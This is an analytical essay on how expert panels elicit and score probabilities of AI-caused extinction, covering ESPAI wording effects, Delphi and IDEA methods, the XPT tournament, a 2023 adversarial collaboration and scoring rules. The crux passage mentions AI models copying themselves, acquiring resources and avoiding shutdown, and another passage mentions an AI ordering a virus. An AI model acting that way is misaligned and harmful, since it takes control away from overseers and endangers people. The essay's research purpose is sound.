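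The wording also affects a risk analysis that starts from the arrival date of advanced AI. With the tasks wording, AI at this level is more likely than not to be feasible by 2047, leaving over 50 years for something to go wrong before 2100, but with the occupations wording, it is less likely than not to be feasible this century.

### ESPAI's three extinction questions

ESPAI also varied its question about extinction. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random, all about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment.

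| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version should get the lower answer, but its median is twice as high. Naming a mechanism may make the disaster easier to imagine. However, the share giving at least 10% rose by only 4 points, from 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. With samples of this size, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. The 100-year limit lowered the share by 6 points, which is the expected direction and slightly more than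 the margin of error. A team that compares wordings should report such shares as well as medians.

AI Impacts takes the similar medians as evidence that the result doesn't depend on the exact wording, which seems right. But all three versions asked for a percentage, so the similar medians can't rule out a bias caused by asking for percentages.

### Does "5%" mean 5%?

AI Impacts disputes the claim that people who answer 5% really mean something far smaller. It argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels they should enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%. This argument assumes that people have a number in mind. Someone who only feels that extinction is very unlikely could answer 5% as easily as 1%.

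AI Impacts' better argument is that if an answer of 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear whether 10% means less than 2%, or what 50% means. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. It would be strange if many researchers believed the risk was above 10% but almost none believed it was about 5%.

AI Impacts also argues that people who have thought a lot about the subject should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, yet their estimates are no lower than other people's. This is weaker evidence, because someone who has announced a percentage may stick to it. AI Impacts adds that it knows of no other case of the huge drop seen in the institute's public survey, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more reliable. But nobody has shown that the percentages are reliable either, so the burden of proof seems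 about equal.

In the general version of the question, 53% of researchers answered below 10%. If all of them meant practically zero, the median would fall from 5% to practically zero. The mean would change little. Even if all of them had answered 5%, changing those answers to zero would lower the mean only from 16.2% to about 13.5%. The finding that nearly half of respondents gave at least 10% would not change. It would be in doubt only if people also write 10% or 15% when they mean "unlikely", as Khan may have done.

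### What a team can do about it

ESPAI's organisers detect format effects by assigning formats at random, but such effects are hard to detect with a small panel. If individual answers typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, a difference of less than about fourfold between two groups of 20 could easily be due to chance. Groups of that size would be large enough to detect an effect similar in size to the one in the public survey, but not a doubling.

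Researchers who find a format effect still have to deal with it. The 2016 ESPAI averaged over its two formats, which is reasonable when one gives 17 years and the other 34. Averaging wouldn't work for 2% and 1 in 30 million, because neither kind of average would represent what anyone believes. The ordinary average is 1%, and the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 39,000.

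With a small panel, it makes more sense to ask each person in both formats, some time apart, and then show them any conflict. The software might display: "You first answered 2%, which is 1 in 50. You have now answered 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. Which is closer to your view, or would you like to give a new figure?" Half of the panel should see the percentage question first and half the odds question. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggested a similar check for related risks, in which someone who gives 1% to extinction from biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics would see that the second is 80% of the first. Showing people such conflicts should make their answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

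Vasco Grilo, another commenter, suspected that forecasters asked about a fall below 5,000 people were imagining the death of 99% to 99.99% of humanity. The threshold is about 99.99994%. Grilo suggested also asking about several death tolls in between. A panellist who gives a 3% chance to the loss of 99% of people and the same chance to a fall below 5,000 would then have to consider whether a disaster that killed 99% would almost certainly kill nearly everyone else.

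On a slider from 0% to 100%, everything below 1% takes up a hundredth of the length. A logarithmic slider gives every factor of ten the same space, so if it runs from 1 in a billion to certainty, the range below 1% takes up seven-ninths of the length. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* lists finer scales among the ways to improve forecasts. But this logarithmic slider can pull answers down, because its midpoint is about 1 in 32,000, just as a percentage slider can pull them up.

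The layout of a scale may affect people's answers. In a study in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), doctors marked probabilities about cancer patients on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt that the line gave them very little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. On a logarithmic line, neatly spaced marks would differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Asking people to choose a range can also distort their answers. If the lowest range is 0% to 20% and the team records its midpoint, someone who believes the risk is 0.1% is recorded as saying 10%. At a Harvard event in 2026, the audience answered a version of ESPAI's question by choosing from a set of ranges, and the median fell in 40–60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the ranges, the self-selected audience and a change to the wording among the likely reasons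 why the result differed from ESPAI's.

**Frequencies and words.** *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1%, but warns that people can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger. Giving the same probability in several forms reduces the confusion, so the screen could show "0.1%, or 1 in 1,000" as the panellist moves the slider. Asking people to picture the frequency may not help much, because the doctors found it very hard to imagine 100 patients with the same rare cancer, and 1,000 versions of the twenty-first century would presumably be harder. Replacing the numbers with words would be worse, since Mandel and Irwin (2023) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that numbers, with or without words, distinguished low probabilities from high ones better than words alone.

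The team can ask whether extinction is more or less likely than an event with a known probability, and narrow the range from there, instead of asking for a number straight away. Runs of coin tosses make good comparisons. The chance of five heads in a row is 1 in 32, ten is about 1 in 1,000, and twenty is about 1 in a million. The list of comparisons should go well below any answer the team expects, and a random half of the panel should see a list that stops at a higher probability. If that half gives higher answers, the list is influencing them.

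The Forecasting Research Institute has been testing which methods give more accurate answers, using questions with known answers, such as how often people die from lightning. In 2024, Karger reported early signs that some methods do better than others at low probabilities, but the study, led by Pavel Atanasov, had forecasts from only a few hundred people at the time. Morris also describes plans to test forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities. If one format did better in these tests, that would be a reason to prefer it, though a forecaster who has learned to estimate deaths from lightning may be no better at estimating deaths from superintelligence.

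**Zeros.** In the XPT, between 3% and 6% of the forecasts on four extinction questions were exactly zero, and superforecasters gave most of them. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could ever change the forecaster's mind. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 0% meant certainty that an event would never occur. It also explained 50% and 100%, but not the difference between 1% and 0.001%. AI Impacts accepts that many of ESPAI's answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. When someone enters zero, the software should ask whether they mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with", and in the second case ask for a number they are confident the probability is below. The team should keep the original zero but also record that number as an upper limit, because some averaging methods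 fail if even one answer is zero.

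## Running the rounds and the discussion

In most protocols, panellists first answer alone, then learn what the others think and why, and then answer again. Protocols differ in how panellists exchange reasons and whether the group must agree at the end. Both choices matter a great deal when estimates are far apart, such as 0.01% and 10%.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In a Delphi study, a method that RAND developed, panellists never meet. They answer anonymously, usually with reasons, then see a summary of the whole panel's answers and comments and answer again. There are typically two or three rounds. Because of the anonymity, reputation has little influence and people can change their minds without embarrassment. The method also works with hundreds of people. Its main weakness is that panellists can't question the person who wrote a comment they find unconvincing.

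The summary can mislead panellists. If 10 of them say 0.01% and 11 say 10%, the median is 10%, and members of the lower group may think they are nearly alone. A histogram would show the split, but only on a logarithmic scale, because bars ten percentage points wide would put 0.01% and 5% together in the lowest bar.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Panellists study the question alone and privately give the lowest probability they find plausible, then the highest, then their best estimate. People who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it when they set the range. Starting with the extremes makes panellists look for reasons why the risk might be small, and then why it might be large, before they choose a best estimate. The organisers show everyone's numbers under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion in which panellists compare evidence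 and check that they have read the question the same way. The panellists then privately give all three numbers again, and the organisers average the revised best estimates.

Suppose Ana's lowest, highest and best estimates are 0.001%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and Ben's are 2%, 30% and 10%. Ben's best estimate is a thousand times Ana's and their ranges don't overlap, so imprecision alone doesn't explain their disagreement. In the discussion, Ben describes how an AI might order a virus from a commercial laboratory, which Ana had not considered. She keeps her best estimate at 0.01% but raises her highest to 1%. A team that had asked only for best estimates would have recorded no change.

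The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, produces one probability distribution for the whole group. A handful of experts meet with a facilitator and review a shared summary of the evidence. Each privately writes down plausible limits, a median and quartiles for the quantity. The facilitator displays these as curves and asks people to explain the differences. The group then has to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The private first step keeps a loud member from influencing the others' initial estimates, and imagining an observer makes it easier for members to accept a curve that differs slightly from their own. But the group reaches agreement in open discussion, so a senior colleague can still press the others until they give in.

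SHELF suits questions on which experts share most of their evidence, such as how much computing power the largest AI training run will use in 2030. It suits extinction poorly, partly because O'Hagan and Oakley designed it for uncertain quantities, and extinction either happens or doesn't. A group split between 0.01% and 10% might also settle on the geometric mean, about 0.3%, which no member believes. IDEA and Delphi are safer for disagreements this large because they keep each expert's own answer through the final round. IDEA seems better for a panel of up to a few dozen, who can talk in small groups with members from both sides, and Delphi for a larger one.

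### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT resembled IDEA in that people answered alone, discussed and then revised, but it went on for months, from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute took 80 experts and 89 superforecasters through four stages, which Karger describes in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris:

1. Forecasters answered alone, before seeing anyone else's forecasts.
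2. They joined teams of people like themselves, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their answers.
3. The organisers combined the teams, so that experts and superforecasters discussed the questions together and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update once more.

Participants had to forecast the main risks for several dates up to 2100 and answer a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total, or about 30,000 each. The Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

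| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about 0.004% | 1 |

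The rows for AI and nuclear war give the medians of the experts in those fields. The institute emphasises that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, which is true in percentage points. For extinction, the gap was 2.6 points on AI and 0.5 on nuclear war, but the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' was almost the same for both.

Karger takes the agreement on natural causes as evidence that experts don't simply exaggerate every small risk. Forecasters have a long record of asteroid strikes to start from, and both groups used it in much the same way. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement about AI may be about how fragile the world is.

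### Why months of discussion changed so few minds

The institute reports that few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants. This is odd, because people who respect each other's judgement usually have some reason to move their views closer together when they learn they disagree.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Forecasters are more careful when events will soon prove them right or wrong, but a forecast for 2100 won't be tested for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The same people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts.

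The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects danger only from systems far more capable than today's would also give ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones. The overestimates are stronger evidence, since we would expect them from people who mostly talk to others who share their worries. But neither finding explains why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts.

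Critics mostly blame the tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote several of them in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted forgetting that intelligent people might consider recent AI progress mostly hype, and being unprepared to argue with them. Damien Laird thought that team discussion had declined over time.

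Other participants described practical problems in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Replies often took more than a week, by which time this person had forgotten the details, and many of the other forecasters' notes seemed hastily written. Another participant had often changed their views in conversation, but possibly never in a comment thread, and wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The order of the stages may have encouraged this, because people spent a whole stage with their own group before meeting the other side.

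Drop-out probably made things worse. A commenter gives rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If these apply to everyone who started, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters were left at the end, and the experts' share had fallen from nearly half to about a third. The bonuses may not have helped either, since rewarding people for persuading others doesn't encourage them to change their own minds.

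If the critics are right, people with more time, better-prepared opponents and real conversations should move closer together.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 worried participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. They expected this second group to put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%.

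The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. The organisers asked sceptics to read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three one-hour sessions with outside experts on AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. Participants had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might settle the argument.

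| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic's forecast was still lower than that of the least worried member of the other group. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but much of that movement had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six cited how the public and policymakers responded to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, and one of them had lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. A fifth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, which the definition did not cover, and the sixth gave no reason.

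The gap doesn't seem to come from either side misunderstanding the other. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the other side's own. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the worried group's list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' own list begins with the argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong, so if they missed the worried group's point, they missed a direct reply to their main argument. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one worried participant making the point, so it may not have come up much.

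In the same comment thread, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT, but not in this project, thought it a bad sign for the worried side that the sceptics hadn't changed their minds. He or she argued that if careful people spend many hours on a long, informal argument and remain unconvinced, the argument is probably weaker than its supporters believe. A participant replied that the organisers had picked these sceptics because they disagreed, and that several worried participants had equally good forecasting records. The superforecaster answered that the XPT's superforecasters, who hadn't been selected for scepticism, hadn't changed their minds either. That is true, but they had worked under the conditions that the critics complained about. It would be a much better test to give a representative group of superforecasters the eight weeks of calls and reading, which nobody has yet done.

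### The search for questions that would change minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", short-run questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. They then chose four for participants to spend about an hour on each. For every question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their estimate of the risk by 2100 would be if the answer were yes.

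One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but that a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they could lower it only to about 0.09% after a "no". The worried group would find a "no" more reassuring, because it would mean that years of progress had not produced these abilities.

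Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap in the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The consistency rule used for conditional trees also limits how much a sceptic can expect their forecast to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. Forecasters can also learn only so much about the 70 years after 2030 from evidence that appears before then.

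The two sides also expected different evidence to change their minds. The worried group's strongest cruxes were mainly about whether researchers could make AI reliably do what people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, hardly mattered to either side. A highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would take a trusted colleague's change of view as a sign of new evidence, though they can't rule out conformity.

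### Closer views over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. The harms were extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

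If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, the chance by 2100 would be about 2.3%, not far from their median of 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by then. Their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe is much lower, probably because they think enough people would survive and recover. The worried group's median for AI killing more than 60% of humanity was 32%, which is 32 times the sceptics' median. For existential catastrophe, the groups differed by a factor of about 170.

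The answers suggested that the sceptics weren't confident of a good outcome but expected trouble to come later. Rodriguez, interviewing Karger, had assumed that they expected society to handle AI safely. Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the disagreement to views that go beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

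### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used Delphi with a much larger panel to compare 24 AI risks. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts received histograms of the panel's answers, other panelists' comments without names, and summaries of those comments. AI wrote at least some of the summaries. The survey software filled in each expert's previous answers, which they could change.

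For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy. Two of them were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
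| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The catastrophic level at first began at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it after pilot testers said it was too low, partly because some risks already do more damage than that every year. They left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion falls into neither level.

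The experts gave their answers for two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations carry on as they are. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
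| AI pursuing goals that conflict with ours | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The threshold for catastrophic harm here is far below extinction. A loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. That helps explain why the experts gave inadvertent false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues admit that the anchors may not match across the columns, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

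The published figures are means, so a minority with high answers can raise them a lot. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk concerning the welfare of AI systems would not materialise, but the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk, including that one. Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own specialities.

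Readers also cannot combine the risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits at least two of them. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability.

They report the final answers but not how far answers moved between rounds, which is a pity in a Delphi study. They have published their data, so someone else may be able to work it out. The comments show that at least a few people revised for good reasons. After reading other comments, one expert changed the rating for schools from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable" to risks from interacting AI systems, explaining that such systems could leak student records and reinforce one another's errors. Others read the comments and said why they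 disagreed. But the pre-filled answers made it easiest to change nothing, so an unchanged rating could reflect either conviction or fatigue.

Experts still disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, particularly for risks with no historical record. Saeri and colleagues suggest using adversarial collaboration to resolve such disagreements. Judging by the 2023 project, this would help explain the disagreements but might not reduce them much.

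### Signs that a round has gone wrong

A round in which nobody changes their answer can still be useful if the team learns why people disagree. Convergence deserves more suspicion. If 12 of 30 panellists move towards the median but only two mention a fact or argument they hadn't considered, the other ten may have copied the group. To test this, the team could show everyone the reasons but show the median to only a random half of the panel. If only that half converges, the cause is the median rather than the reasons. The team should also ask everyone who changes an answer why they did, because they may be responding to the news, as several people were in the 2023 project.

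A team should also write down one rule for agreement before the first round and keep to it, because it is otherwise easy to decide afterwards that the panel has agreed. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median. In their article, more than 60% also had to fall exactly on the median, but the supplement gives this threshold as more than 50%.

To check for deference in a live discussion, the organisers can compare each person's revised answer with the first answers of everyone who spoke. If most people have moved towards the best-known member's answer, and few can explain why, status has probably influenced the result. The facilitator can reduce this by asking junior members to speak first and the most senior one last. Code names help only if written comments don't reveal who wrote them, so someone should remove phrases such as "as I argued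 in my book".

Experts who drop out between rounds can shift the median even if nobody changes their mind, so the team should publish separate first-round medians for those who left and those who stayed. It should also ask experts why they left, because it is a problem if they felt that nobody was listening to sceptics but harmless if they were just busy that month.

**Unread rationales.** Reading the XPT's five million words at 250 words a minute would take about 330 hours, so participants can have read only a small part of what the others wrote. A team can limit each rationale to 200 words and record whether panellists open the ones they are sent. A better check is to have panellists state the other side's strongest argument before they revise their forecasts, and let someone from that side judge whether they got it right. Summaries save time, but a panel that reads only a summary relies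 on its writer to represent the comments accurately. If a language model writes the summary, one person from each side should compare it with the original comments before the next round opens.

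## Scoring forecasters and checking for overconfidence about rare events

After the last round, the team wants to know whose probabilities to trust. The usual approach is to score forecasters on questions that have already resolved. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable aren't proper. Suppose a team counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and penalizes forecasters by the distance between their forecast and the outcome. Someone who thinks an event is 10% likely expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if they say 10%, but 0.10 if they say 0%. Under this rule, anyone who thinks extinction is less than 50% likely minimizes their expected penalty by forecasting 0%.

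### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score solves this by squaring the distance. If someone believes the probability is q but says p, their expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same whatever the person says, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. In the example above, the average penalty is now 0.09 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying 0%, so the person scores better by answering honestly.

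The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. If an event has probability q and the forecaster gives it probability p, the expected score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which rises as p approaches q and peaks when they are equal.

Both rules therefore reward honesty, but they differ in how much they penalise errors about rare events. The table shows the expected extra loss from stating a probability other than the true one.

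| True chance | Forecast | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | Infinite |

Suppose a forecaster says 1% when the true risk is 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for this tenfold exaggeration is less than a hundredth of the penalty for saying 60% when the true probability is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, it is about a third. If a team paid $1,000 per point, the exaggeration would cost the forecaster an average of about 8 cents under the Brier score and $7 under the logarithmic score. Payments based on the Brier score would therefore give forecasters little reason to think harder about small risks.

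Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risk, partly for this reason. (Their version of the Brier score doubles the Brier figures above.) They also like that someone who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens, and so can never recover. An infinite penalty is unworkable in practice, so a team has to set a lowest permitted forecast. This minimum should be far below any answer the team expects. If it is 0.01%, for example, people who believe in much smaller risks can't express them.

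Some researchers want to penalise underestimates more than overestimates, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues oppose this. They would collect unbiased forecasts and then let policymakers decide how cautious to be, because the field would lose credibility if people inflated their forecasts, even for a good cause. Their approach seems right, and it also avoids counting caution twice, once in the forecast and again in the policy.

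How forecasters are rewarded matters as much as the scoring formula. Suppose 20 forecasters all think that each of ten independent events is 10% likely, and the only prize goes to the best total Brier score. If everyone is honest, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of winning. If one of them instead says 0% for all ten, that forecaster has a 35% chance of winning outright, because that is the chance that none of the events happens. Paying everyone according to their own score removes this incentive to exaggerate. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that even Good Judgment Open, a large public forecasting site, used a scoring rule that was not proper.

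No version of these rules works for extinction, because a team could score the forecasts only if extinction didn't happen. Someone who believes the risk is 10% would therefore get the best score under either rule by reporting 0%.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters against the forecasts of other skilled forecasters instead of against the outcome. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Anyone who expects the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly should do the same, because their best guess at the truth is also their best guess at that median.

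*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what can go wrong when three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none can gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the other two must do it too in order to match that answer and win.

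This solution assumes that people who do the work expect one another to reach the same answer. Forecasters disagree about AI extinction, and many of them know it. In the paper's model, forecasters care about both being right and winning the prize, so each reports a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. Suppose a safety researcher believes the risk is 10% and expects the other team's median to be 1%. If truth and the prize matter equally, the researcher's best report is 5.5%. If the prize matters three times as much as truth, it is 3.25%. The model avoids this conflict between truth and the prize by assuming that each person's own evidence is also their best guide to what others will say.

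Reciprocal scoring rewards guessing the consensus whenever forecasters expect others to disagree with them. Karger and colleagues answer this objection by saying that people have no reason to expect biased answers from a team with an excellent record. Their reply holds for superforecasters predicting other superforecasters, but not for a mixed panel whose members have already seen each other's numbers.

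Private information causes a similar problem, because forecasters score better if they ignore a fact that the other team won't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But if an employee of an AI company has seen a confidential test of an unreleased model, outsiders have almost no chance of finding it. Reciprocal scoring would reward that employee for ignoring the information the team recruited them for.

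In the main experiment, in June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy (the organisers called this Brier scoring), another competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. The median errors of the first two groups were almost identical, at 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the third group's average error. The third group's median error was 0.34 standard deviations below that average, because a few very bad forecasters raised the average. Seventeen superforecasters did better than all three groups, with a typical error 0.87 standard deviations below the same average.

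The experiment shows that asking people to predict skilled forecasters' answers can motivate as much effort as asking them to predict the facts. But it used short-run questions on which superforecasters do well, so the two tasks were nearly the same. It doesn't show what happens when the skilled forecasters are all wrong.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of US deaths from COVID-19, with and without 13 policies such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020, with no change in policy, was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the count was already near 317,000 by late September. Forecasters who made the same mistake would have earned good reciprocal scores.

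The teams' agreement on policies is hard to interpret too. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that forecasters could match the scientific findings on such policies by finding the best paper and copying its results. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, though by only about 15% on average.

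In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of the risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This may mean that better forecasters see less danger. It could also mean that people whose views were closer to the majority's found the majority easier to predict.

A team can get some of the benefit without distorting the estimate by asking both "What probability do you give?" and "What will the other team's median be?", then publishing answers to the first question and scoring answers to the second. Karger and colleagues propose this pairing in their 2022 paper, calling it "shadowing". The two questions need clear labels, since LEAP's three-scenario question showed how easily people confuse their own view with a forecast of the panel's.

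In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, people also give their own answer and predict everyone else's. Answers score well if they turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel puts the risk above 10%, but panellists predicted on average that only 20% would. Those who gave the high answer score about ln(30 ÷ 20) = 0.41, while the others score about −0.13, even though they are the majority. This is meant to reward honesty because people treat their own view as evidence of what others think, so they should expect everyone else to underestimate how common it is. The method protects an honest minority better than reciprocal scoring does, and Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which it made answers to online surveys more honest. But it needs a large panel whose members start from similar assumptions, which is doubtful here, and an honest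 answer can still be badly wrong.

### The record so far

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers reviewed them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had considered all four of the outcomes about AI performance unlikely.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
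|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four of these results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they aren't independent tests. If they were, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which we get by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the results. If we count them as a single test of average strength, the evidence favours the experts by slightly less than 3 to 1. The right figure is probably somewhere in between.

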